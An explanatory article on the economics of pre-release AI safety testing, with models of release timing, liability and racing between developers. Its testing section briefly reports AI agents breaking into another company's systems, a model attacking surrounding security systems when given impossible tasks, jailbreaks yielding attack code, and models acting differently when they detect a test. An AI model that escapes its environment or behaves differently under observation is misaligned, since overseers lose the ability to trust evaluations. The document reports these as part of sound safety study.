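# Growth incentives and under-investment in safety testing before AI models are released

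## What safety testing before release is, and what underfunding it would mean

Pre-release safety testing is the work an AI company does, before it offers a model to customers, to find out whether the model could cause serious harm and to fix what it finds. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European AI law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

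Safety testing matters most at frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete hard for customers and earn nothing from a model that is still in testing. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), an economic study of release timing, reports the common concern that the drive to outpace rivals leads companies to devote less time and fewer resources to risk. To judge whether companies spend too little, we need to know what the testing involves and how much would be enough.

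### From a trained model to a released one

Safety testing before release usually begins with dangerous-capability tests, which measure what a model could do on its own or for someone who wanted to cause harm. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, reports such tests in three areas.

- In biology, Astra answered 322 questions about virology experiments. Human virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI had set its warning level at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.8%.
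- In cybersecurity, OpenAI's experts told the model to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no further ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release.
- In AI research, it had to find 41 real bugs that had cost OpenAI's own researchers hours or days. It scored 78%, still below the level at which OpenAI would have raised its risk rating.

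OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a first for its models, and "High" for biology and chemistry. It treats such scores as a lower bound because better prompts or tools might bring out more ability. Safety training also hides ability, because a model gets no credit for questions it refuses. OpenAI therefore also reports what the score would be if every refusal counted as a right answer, which raised Astra's score on one biology test from 63% to 90%. For the most dangerous subjects, it tests a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual training to refuse.

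Testers also try to provoke harmful behaviour, which the industry calls red-teaming. Much of it is a search for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI ran automated attackers against Astra and let them read the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which an outside attacker could not see. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help write software attacks. OpenAI added protections against these jailbreaks and continued the attacks with the protections in place.

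A model can also do harm when no user wants it to. AI agents running a hacking test for OpenAI once broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test prompted by this incident, in which the model gets a very hard or impossible task and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. It is unclear how reassuring Astra's result is. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

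Outside evaluators repeat part of this work and add their own tests. The nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities, and the security company Irregular gave it 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, while its predecessor solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which is more reassuring than the result OpenAI's own experts got with the browser. Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks and received feedback on which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that none of them found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs most of its evaluations in-house. In the system card for its June 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic adds that outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without its training against harmful behaviour, and that it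 considers their findings when deciding whether to launch.

Developers then fix the problems and test again, because a result for one version of a model and its safeguards may not hold for the next. This retesting is easy to cut short. In April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal" jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute was not able to verify the final configuration, and the model went on sale anyway.

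After testing, the developer has to decide whether to release the model and how widely. Under its governance framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further protections reduce that risk. OpenAI released Astra widely but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. Because the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview had jumped so far, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make it generally available and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

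### What testing costs

A developer pays for all this in staff, compute (the use of specialised chips), outside testers and delay.

The staff are often scarce specialists. Anthropic ran two trials to find out whether its June 2026 models could help with biological or chemical weapons. One had five three-person teams, each with a PhD biologist, and the other had ten PhD chemists, three of whom had only the internet to help them. Six more biologists, each working with an expert in language models, spent 16 hours on a related exercise. Outside specialists graded the results, so a trial like this means paying fees as well as salaries. Outside testers also need special access to the model and someone to act on what they find.

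OpenAI has reported that one measured portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra took about 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). This count leaves out the attacking models, so the total was higher. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the measured portion would cost $400,000. Monitoring is a heavier burden. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute needed to watch its models for dangerous actions during training and evaluation at roughly 20% of the compute used to run those models.

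Delay is often the largest of the four costs. While a finished model waits, the developer keeps paying for staff and data centres without earning the new revenue. If the model would add $1.2 billion a year to profit, each month of delay costs $100 million, or 250 times the red-teaming bill above. A model also loses value with age. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its newest model was three to six months behind the leaders, so a leader that waited one month would have lost between a sixth and a third of its lead over DeepSeek, along with any advantage from being first.

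Testing delays a release only if it continues after the model is otherwise ready. Developers test early versions during training, but fixes and retests are the hardest to do early because they need something close to the final version. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, including a two-week pause in some training, but it did not estimate the cost of the lost time in dollars.

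A developer can sometimes release a model sooner by inconveniencing customers, without making the model less safe. Anthropic says that to launch Fable 5 sooner, it prioritized the robustness and coverage of the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, and left their precision for later. In the meantime, some customers' harmless requests would trigger the filters.

### When spending is too low

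Underfunding means spending less money, compute or time on testing than would maximise benefits minus harms for everyone affected. A developer can release a model that still carries some risk without having underfunded its testing, because delay also harms the patients, programmers and students who go without a useful tool in the meantime. An accident doesn't prove underfunding, since even the right amount of testing misses some problems. The relevant comparison is between the amount of testing that is best for the firm and the amount that is best for society, including the firm.

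The two amounts differ because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of a firm's choice that fall on others and do not enter its profit. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital network, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage, and the developer pays only its liability, the part that courts or contracts make it cover. This externality leads firms to test too little. Another has the opposite effect. Users usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, so society loses more from a delay than the firm does. This externality alone would make a firm that considered only its own profit too slow to release.

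Choi and colleagues show exactly where the two cancel out, for a firm with no rivals. Let a safe model earn the firm a profit of 1 and give consumers a further benefit of C. Let an unsafe one do harm of D to society, of which the firm pays L. The firm's incentives match society's when

D / L = 1 + C.

If consumers gain as much as the firm does (C = 1), a firm that pays for half of the harm it causes will release at the socially best time. If it pays for less than half, it is too willing to release.

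Some externalities are spillovers, meaning knowledge, harm or reputation that passes from one firm to others without payment. When a developer publishes a way to block a family of jailbreaks, its rivals can use it to make their own models safer. When one developer has a bad accident, customers may lose trust in the others too. A firm that cares only about its own profit has no reason to consider these effects on other developers when it sets its testing budget.

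### An illustrative example

The figures in this example are invented; only the way they fit together matters. Suppose that after m months of testing the chance of a serious failure is

10% × e^(−m/2).

Suppose an untested model has a 10% chance of failing, and each month of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. The risk never reaches zero, just as a clean test result doesn't prove that a model is safe. A failure would cost the firm $5 billion and society as a whole $50 billion. Each month of delay costs $100 million, and for simplicity the example ignores the other costs of testing.

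The firm wants to keep the sum of two costs as low as possible:

0.1 × loss × e^(−m/2) + delay cost × m.

It should go on testing as long as a little more time lowers the expected loss by more than the delay costs. The expected loss falls at a rate of (0.1 × loss / 2) × e^(−m/2) per month. Setting this equal to the monthly delay cost and solving for m gives

m = 2 ln(0.1 × loss / (2 × delay cost)).

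For the firm, 0.1 × $5 billion is $500 million. Dividing that by $200 million, which is twice the delay cost, gives 2.5, and 2 ln 2.5 is about 1.8 months. The other cases use the same calculation.

| Whose choice | Loss from a failure | Cost of a month's delay | Best testing time | Chance of failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $5bn | $100m | 1.8 months | 4% |
| Society, same delay cost | $50bn | $100m | 6.4 months | 0.4% |
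| Society, if users also lose by waiting | $50bn | $400m | 3.7 months | 1.6% |
| The firm, if growth doubles its delay cost | $5bn | $200m | 0.4 months | 8% |
| The firm, if growth also doubles its possible loss | $10bn | $200m | 1.8 months | 4% |

The firm stops testing about 4.6 months too early if delay costs society no more than it costs the firm, and about 1.8 months too early if delay costs society $400 million a month. Even in the second case, the firm's choice leaves society about $470 million worse off, on average, than the best choice would. If a month's delay cost society $1 billion, ten times what it costs the firm, the firm would test for the right length of time, because a failure also costs society ten times what it costs the firm. If delay cost society more than $1 billion a month, the firm would test for too long. Choi and colleagues found the same balance of ratios.

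The last two rows show the effect of growth. When faster growth doubles the cost of each month of waiting, the firm cuts its testing from 1.8 months to 0.4, and the chance of failure doubles. If waiting cost $250 million a month, the firm would not test at all. But if growth doubles both the cost of waiting and the loss from a failure, for example because a bigger company has more customers and assets at stake, the firm still tests for 1.8 months. An incentive to grow therefore reduces testing only if it raises the cost of waiting by a larger proportion than the cost of failure.

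The example treats all the danger as a single event at release. Economists who study dangerous technologies more often use a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. A hazard of 2% a year gives about an 18% chance of disaster over ten years. In such models, safety spending lowers the hazard, and the benefit lasts as long as the hazard stays lower.

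Whether real developers underfund testing depends partly on how much a firm loses by waiting and how much it pays when things go wrong. The loss of $100 million a month in the example was an assumption, and the true figure depends on how quickly a model loses its value and how much a firm gains by being early. The firm in the example paid a tenth of the damage, but the real share depends on courts, insurers and customers.

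The firm in the example had no rivals. In practice, a rival's release date changes how much a developer loses by waiting, and the developer may also change its own rules in response. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had added a line to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With several firms, we look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. In an equilibrium, every firm may be testing for less time than all of them would like, yet none can do better by waiting longer on its own.

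## What growth theory says about research and safety spending

In economics, growth theory explains why living standards rise over decades. Better technology accounts for most of the rise, but economists disagree on how to model it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an exogenous growth model as one that assumes steady technological progress without explaining it. In an endogenous growth model, technology improves because firms pay for research that they expect to be profitable. Economists can use such a model to compare the amount of research that firms choose with the amount that would be best for society.

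### Research as an investment

Unlike most goods, ideas are nonrival, which means any number of people can use the same one at once. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in his talk *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) that a million workers need a million computers, but a single new idea can make all of those workers more productive.

Research is hard to pay for because an idea, once it exists, costs almost nothing to use again. If every firm could copy it freely, competition would push the price down towards the cost of copying, and nobody would recover the cost of the research. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer therefore treats ideas as "partially excludable". Inventors can't stop others from learning from an invention, but they can stop others from selling it, for example with a patent. That monopoly lets them charge enough to pay for the research.

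In Romer's model, skilled people choose between making goods and doing research. If H of them do research and A designs already exist, the number of new designs each year is

δ × H × A,

where δ measures how productive researchers are. A appears in the formula because researchers can learn from all earlier designs for free. A firm that buys a new design earns a monopoly profit of π a year from it, for ever. At an interest rate of r, the design is worth π / r. For example, a profit of $50 million a year is worth $1 billion at 5% interest. Skilled people move into research until it pays no better than making goods, which happens when

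wage = δ × A × π / r.

The left side is the cost of employing one more researcher for a year, and the right side is the value of the designs that researcher produces in that time.

Romer found that too few people work in research. Each design makes later research more productive, and nobody pays the inventor for that. Users also gain more from a new product than the monopolist who sells it can charge them.

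In Romer's model new products never make old ones worthless, which is a poor description of AI, where models lose much of their value within months. Aghion and Howitt (1992), in *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction*, made replacement the source of growth. In their model each innovation is a better version of an existing product, and the innovator takes the market from the previous leader. The new leader's profit lasts only until someone else innovates, so the innovation is worth

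V = π / (r + d),

where d is the rate at which rivals displace the leader. Firms hire researchers up to the point where

cost of a researcher = λ × V,

where λ is the rate at which one researcher produces innovations.

Suppose a research team costs $20 million a year and has a 10% chance each year of producing the next innovation. The team breaks even if the innovation is worth $200 million. If the innovation would earn $50 million a year, the interest rate is 5%, and newer innovations displace it at a rate of 20% a year, it is worth exactly that: 50 / (0.05 + 0.20) = $200 million. If rivals do more research and the displacement rate rises to 45% a year, the innovation is worth only $100 million, and the firm would lose money on the team. A firm that expects a lot of research in the future therefore has less reason to do research now.

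AI may speed up this displacement. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds AI research tools to a model of this type. The tools help a firm combine ideas from distant fields, but they also help its rivals, so leaders lose their position sooner and ambitious research becomes less profitable. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) mentions an extreme case in which rivals take over so quickly that people stop investing in research and growth slows or even ends. Both models are about firms that use AI in their research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* assumes that these firms buy AI from a single supplier and does not model that supplier's decisions.

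### Why firms can do too much research or too little

Business stealing is profit that an innovator gains only because a rival loses it, so it adds nothing to the economy as a whole. In an earlier version of their paper, Aghion and Howitt (1990) showed that business stealing can lead firms to innovate too much, making the economy grow too fast. They also found that a free market tends to make each innovation too small, which partly offsets the effect on growth.

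Jones and Williams (2000), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, put business stealing into a single model with three other distortions:

- **Uncaptured benefits.** Customers gain more from a product than they pay for it, so firms do too little research.
- **Spillovers to later research.** Later inventors learn from a discovery without paying for it, which also leads to too little research. The effect reverses if today's researchers use up the easy discoveries and leave only hard ones.
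- **Duplication.** Several teams chase the same discovery, and each ignores the fact that its success makes the others' work redundant. This leads to too much research.
- **Business stealing.** This also leads to too much research.

The break-even team's innovation, which is worth $200 million to the firm, shows how these distortions combine. Suppose $40 million of the $50 million annual profit comes from the previous leader, so the economy gains only $10 million a year. That gain is permanent, because whoever displaces the firm will build on its innovation, and $10 million a year forever is worth $200 million at 5% interest. Business stealing and spillovers therefore cancel out, and the firm has exactly the right incentive. These figures are invented, and small changes to them would make the incentive too strong or too weak.

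| Change to the example | Worth to the firm | Worth to society | Amount of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200m | $200m | Right |
| Customers gain an extra $10m a year that they don't pay for | $200m | $400m | Too little |
| The previous leader loses $45m a year, not $40m | $200m | $100m | Too much |
| Half the time, another team would have made the same discovery anyway | $200m | $100m | Too much |
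| Customers gain the extra $10m, and half the discoveries are duplicates | $200m | $200m | Right |

Theory alone therefore can't settle whether firms do too much research. When Jones and Williams chose realistic values for the four distortions, they found that the economy typically does too little.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, measured two of the distortions directly. Using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001, they calculated how similar each pair of companies' patents were and how much their markets overlapped. When companies with similar technology did more research, a firm's productivity and market value rose, which indicates a spillover. When companies in the same markets did more research, a firm's market value fell, which indicates business stealing. The spillover effect was much larger. They estimated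 that research returned about 55% a year to society and 21% to the firm that paid for it.

These figures are averages over many industries, most of them unlike frontier AI. If they did apply to AI, they would suggest that companies invest too little in developing it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could automate the economy, has an optional setting that makes investment decisions ignore part of the benefit that AI research brings to others. With this setting on, the simulated economy underinvests in AI. So the standard theory of research gives no general reason to think that AI is advancing too fast. Anyone arguing that safety is underfunded has to show that companies spend on the wrong mix of research.

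### Splitting research into capability and safety

The classic growth models do not include safety testing. In them, research creates new products or improves old ones, and the products never harm anyone. To apply the theory to safety, we have to extend it by splitting research into capability research, which makes an AI model more useful, and safety work, which makes it less dangerous. The same distortions then affect the two differently.

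Business stealing mostly encourages capability research. A developer with a better model can take customers from its rivals, but more thorough testing will attract few customers unless buyers can see the difference and care about it. When several firms compete to develop the same innovation, which economists call a patent race, the extra effort goes into finishing first.

Developers don't capture all the benefits of research or safety work, which discourages them from doing either, but probably discourages safety work more. Customers pay for at least part of what they gain from a better model. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to potential victims, who may not be customers, and the developer benefits only by avoiding liability and harm to its reputation.

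Spillovers depend on the kind of safety work. Rivals can use a published defence against jailbreaks, but a particular test result is much less useful to them, because GPT-6 Astra's virology score is little evidence of how dangerous another developer's model is. Capability ideas also spread between developers, so it isn't obvious whether spillovers discourage investment in safety research more than in capability research.

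Duplication is mainly a problem for capability research, where several developers spend heavily to reach similar abilities. Each developer has a different model to test, so safety tests don't duplicate each other even when they look repetitive. Designing the tests is an exception, because developers could do that work once and share it.

These differences affect how a developer divides its spending between capability and safety. For example, a developer that wants the highest profit spends on each until the last $1 million brings in the same amount in both, say $1.2 million.

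Suppose $0.7 million of the $1.2 million gain from capability spending is taken from rivals, and customers gain another $0.5 million they don't pay for. Society then gains 1.2 − 0.7 + 0.5 = $1 million, which only just covers the cost.

For safety, the $1.2 million is damage the developer no longer expects to pay for. If the developer pays for a tenth of all damage, society avoids $12 million in expected damage. Moving $1 million from capability to safety would therefore make society $11 million better off and cost the developer almost nothing.

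The answer depends mostly on how much of the damage the developer pays for. If it paid for all the damage, the last $1 million of safety work would bring society only $1.2 million, and moving $1 million from capability to safety would gain $0.2 million. If, in addition, customers gained more than $0.7 million from capability without paying for it, the developer would be spending too much on safety compared with capability.

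Faster displacement also weakens a firm's incentive to test for safety, because the firm has less to lose from an accident but saves almost as much by skipping a month of tests. With displacement at 20% a year, the leader in the earlier example can expect to stay ahead for five years, and its position is worth $200 million. At 95% a year, it could expect to lead for about one year, and its position would be worth $50 million. An accident that drove away all its customers would cost it the full value of its position, while a month's delay costs about $4 million in lost profit in both cases. The effect is weaker if most of the cost of an accident comes from lawsuits, because that cost doesn't depend on how long the firm would have stayed ahead.

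### How much safety spending society would want

Economists often work out what is best for society by imagining a planner, a single decision-maker who controls all spending and wants to make people as well off as possible. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this approach to the risk that AI causes human extinction.

The argument starts with the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they decide, for example, how safe to make a road. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. If that risk falls within the next 20 years, people could justify paying about 5% of GDP every year to eliminate it.

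Spending won't remove the risk completely, so Jones also takes into account how well it works. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety. They should spend more on safety until the last dollar gives them as much benefit as it would if they consumed it. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this means that

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

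Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious starting value. He uses 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives a cautious estimate of the best level of safety spending, and even that is 1.8% of GDP.

In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on how much people already spend. The main case has a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

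| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Every row except the last counts only people alive today, so the result doesn't depend on how one values future generations.

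Changing several assumptions at once can change the answer a lot. Jones ran 10 million simulations with risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of values for how well spending works. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar does too little good, which happens if the risk is very small or very hard to reduce. For example, if the risk in the main case were 0.1%, the best level under Jones's formula would be zero. The 65% and 33% figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that safety spending is or isn't worthwhile in reality.

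Actual spending is far lower. In his 2025 talk, Jones guessed that all companies and other organisations together spent "maybe a billion dollars" a year on AI safety. He thought $100 billion, about 0.3% of US GDP, would be easy to justify, and concluded that the world was probably spending 100 times too little. According to a Stanford article by Gilson (2026), 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion.

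The $1 billion is a rough guess, but even if the true figure were $10 billion, 1% of GDP would still be 31 times higher. The assumption about how well the money works is weaker, because nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars lowers the risk of extinction. If spending suddenly rose a hundredfold, there would soon be too few people who know how to do the work. Jones's estimate also covers anything that reduces the risk, so it doesn't show how much should go to testing models before release.

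Other models of a planner's choices also support more spending. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares several futures, including ones in which AI takes control from humans and people die out immediately or later. The planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, even if it were unlikely. If no amount of spending could remove the risk, the planner might prefer not to build such AI at all. That preference can reverse if there is no limit to how much better off people can become, because the possible gain can then outweigh the risk. Even then, the planner would pay heavily to reduce the risk.

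A planner who spends a lot on safety may still not want to delay AI. In his talk, Jones described an earlier model in which AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. The risk the planner accepts depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, the planner would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, the planner would accept only 2%, or even 0.5%. But if AI also halved death rates, even the most cautious of these planners would accept a chance of about one in four. A long delay for testing could therefore lead to more deaths as well as lost income. The case for spending more on tests is stronger than the case for holding a useful model back for years.

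### Whether faster growth can be safer

In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that slower progress is not necessarily safer. They point out that stopping is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. Further progress could bring solutions, and it would also make people richer and more willing to pay for safety.

The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* contains the basic argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard of disaster depends on how advanced technology is. The chance of surviving for good is

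e^(−cumulative risk),

where cumulative risk is the sum of the hazard over all future years.

Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology with a hazard of 1% a year and is then safe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78%. If progress stops halfway through, the hazard stays at 1% a year forever and disaster is eventually certain.

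This result holds only if society eventually reaches a safe stage. If the hazard never falls towards zero, disaster is certain and faster progress only changes when it happens. To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce it. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot, so the planner accepts dangerous technology. As people get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable relative to survival, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard can therefore rise and then fall. The planner also spends more on safety now if a better future is coming, because there is more to lose.

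The model does not support cutting safety spending to grow faster, because safety spending is what lowers the hazard in this version. The result also applies to faster progress across the board, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety tools and policy improve only at their old pace. In that example, faster growth reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. Frontier AI could resemble this example if developers put extra money into capability without expanding safety work.

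The danger may also come from introducing a technology rather than from having it. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, introducing the same technologies faster changes when a disaster might happen, but not how likely it is overall. This may be a better description of AI releases. Ten releases with a 1% chance of disaster each give a total chance of about 10%, whether they take five years or ten. In this case, speed is harmful only if it makes each release more dangerous. For example, if developers move faster by testing less, and the chance rises to 2% per release, the total is about 18%.

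The 2025 paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to choose between faster growth and safety. The model can't show whether AI is already past that point, because nobody knows how the hazard responds to speed.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes a stronger case for caution. In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but may turn out to do serious damage, and society learns about the danger over time. Once an industry has adopted the technology, it may not be able to go back. The best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster happens and the danger looks smaller. Faster growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly when a more productive technology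 would also do more damage.

The two models differ mainly in what happens while society waits. Waiting prolongs an existing danger in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's it gives society time to learn before doing something irreversible. Testing an AI model before release is closer to the second case, because the tests produce information and the unreleased model can do little harm to the public. Waiting helps less if customers can already get an equally dangerous model from someone else.

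### Why planner's models do not predict what firms do

In the models of Jones; Growiec and Prettner; and Trammell and Aschenbrenner, one planner makes every decision, so there are no competing AI developers. Acemoglu and Lensman include firms and find that they adopt a technology too fast when they don't pay for all the damage it causes. But these firms use the technology rather than racing each other to develop it.

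Leaving out competition makes the models easier to solve. It also avoids arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete, which is why Epoch AI used a planner in *GATE*. But the results are then only a benchmark for how much society should spend under certain assumptions. A developer's actual spending depends on its own costs and benefits.

Competition also weakens the argument that richer societies will choose to be safer. In a 2019 online discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that countries, however rich, may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear falling behind. The same could be true of AI companies. Unlike a planner, a company with enough money to slow down may still worry that its rivals won't.

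Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides for a talk, that AI companies don't take into account the risks they create for everyone else. His figures show how large the gap could be between what avoiding a risk is worth to the public and what it is worth to a company's owners. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, it is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. If the owners of a $1 trillion company care only about their investment, the most they can lose is the whole company, and avoiding a 1% chance of that is worth $10 billion to them. The value to the American public is 3,400 times as high. The gap would be smaller if the owners also counted the risk to their own lives and families.

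## The choice between releasing now and testing first

A developer with a finished model can sell it immediately, or test it first and sell it only if it passes. Choi and colleagues modelled this choice, first for a firm alone in its market and then for two competitors. They assume that testing takes time but no money, so a firm under-invests in testing by releasing too early.

### A firm with no rivals

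The model has two periods. The firm can release its AI system in the first, or test it in the first and release it in the second. A safe system earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale. With probability λ, the system is dangerous and causes a disaster as soon as it goes on sale, and the firm then pays L in liability and withdraws it. Profits and losses in the second period count δ times as much as those in the first.

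The test never flags a safe model, but it catches a dangerous one only with probability β. For example, if a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5%.

If the firm releases now, its expected profit is

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

If it tests first and releases only after a clean result, its expected profit is

δ × [(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

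Releasing now is better when

λ < 1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

Suppose the two periods count equally (δ = 1), the test catches 80% of dangerous models, and liability is 2. The firm then releases without testing whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is below 38%. If that chance is 20%, waiting costs the firm 0.8 in expected first-period profit, while the test saves it 0.32 in expected liability.

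Society also counts the consumers' gain, C, and the whole of the damage, D. Releasing now is best for society when

λ < (1 + C) / (1 + C + [1 − δ(1 − β)]D).

With C = 1 and D = 20, this threshold is only 11%. At a 20% chance of danger, an untested release would make society worse off by 0.8 on average, while testing first would make it better off by 0.8. The firm's threshold matches society's if the liability L equals D / (1 + C), which is 10 here. The same liability also corrects the firm's decision about when to abandon a model.

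| Whose choice | Release untested | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm, with a liability of 2 | Below 38% | 38% to 71% | Above 71% |
| Society | Below 11% | 11% to 33% | Above 33% |
| The firm, with a liability of 10 | Below 11% | 11% to 33% | Above 33% |

Better tests help only a little. With a liability of 2, even a perfect test would lower the firm's threshold only from 38% to 33%, because testing would still take up half of the firm's potential selling time. A test that catches less than a share δ / (1 + δ) of dangerous models (half in this example) has no effect, because the firm either releases at once or never releases. Such a test would not benefit society either, since a release that the firm can reverse reveals more.

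Both thresholds therefore depend heavily on whether the firm can withdraw a dangerous model. If it could not, and the harm continued in the second period, the firm's threshold would fall from 38% to 22% and society's from 11% to 5%. The developer of an open-weight model is close to this position because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters.

### A rival that might release first

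The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. To study this risk, Choi and colleagues add a second firm with its own model and private test. If both firms are selling, they split the market equally, and each takes half the profit or liability it would have had alone. If only one releases in the first period and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives. Its first-mover advantage is k − ½, the extra share it gets from releasing first.

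The first firm might keep more than half for several reasons. It can use data from its customers to improve its model, and a better model can help its researchers build the next one. Customers who have built a model into their work may also find it hard to switch. The advantage is smaller if rivals can get the same data or if extra data soon stops helping, and its size in the AI market is uncertain.

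The case of a perfect test is the easiest to follow. Suppose the rival releases now. By releasing too, the firm takes on half of the first-period result, which is a loss if λL is greater than 1 − λ. In the second period, its early release makes a difference only if both models are safe. It then has half of the market instead of 1 − k. If the rival's model is dangerous, the rival has left and the firm gets the whole market either way. If the firm's own model is dangerous, it has no sales in the second period either way. So releasing now pays if

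δ × Pr(both safe) × (k − ½) > ½ × [λL − (1 − λ)].

Suppose each model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, liability is 2, the first mover keeps 75% of the market and the two periods count equally. The expected first-period loss is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and half of that is 0.10. If the two models' dangers are independent, both are safe with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The gain from releasing now is then 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09, which is slightly less than the 0.10 loss, so the firm waits.

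Now suppose the models tend to have the same flaws. With a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are safe is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

If ρ is 0.5, this is 0.48, the gain rises to 0.12, and a firm does better by releasing now, but only if its rival releases too. A firm that released alone would bear the whole first-period loss of 0.2.

| Correlation | What the rival does | Firm's profit if it releases now | Firm's profit if it tests first |
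|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests first | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 0 | Releases now | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | Tests first | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | Releases now | 0.26 | 0.24 |

If the dangers are independent, each firm does better by testing first, whatever its rival does. If their correlation is 0.5, there are two equilibria. In one, both firms test, each expects a payoff of 0.36, and neither wants to rush. In the other, both release untested and each expects only 0.26, but a firm that tested while its rival released would get 0.24. This second equilibrium is a race to the bottom, in which both firms test less than they would jointly prefer. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out, because each firm rushes only if it expects the other to. If the first mover kept more than 92% of the market, each firm would release at once even if it expected its rival to wait, and the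 race would be the only equilibrium.

A liability that gives a lone firm the right incentive may not be enough for two rivals. Suppose the same firms have a correlation of 0.5 and a perfect test, a disaster costs society 20, and C is 1. Society is then better off if both firms test once the chance of danger is above 9%. With a liability of 10, the right level for a lone firm, a race is still possible when the chance of danger is between 9% and 13%. With a liability of 2, both firms prefer to release untested when the chance is below 33%, and a race is possible between 33% and 41%.

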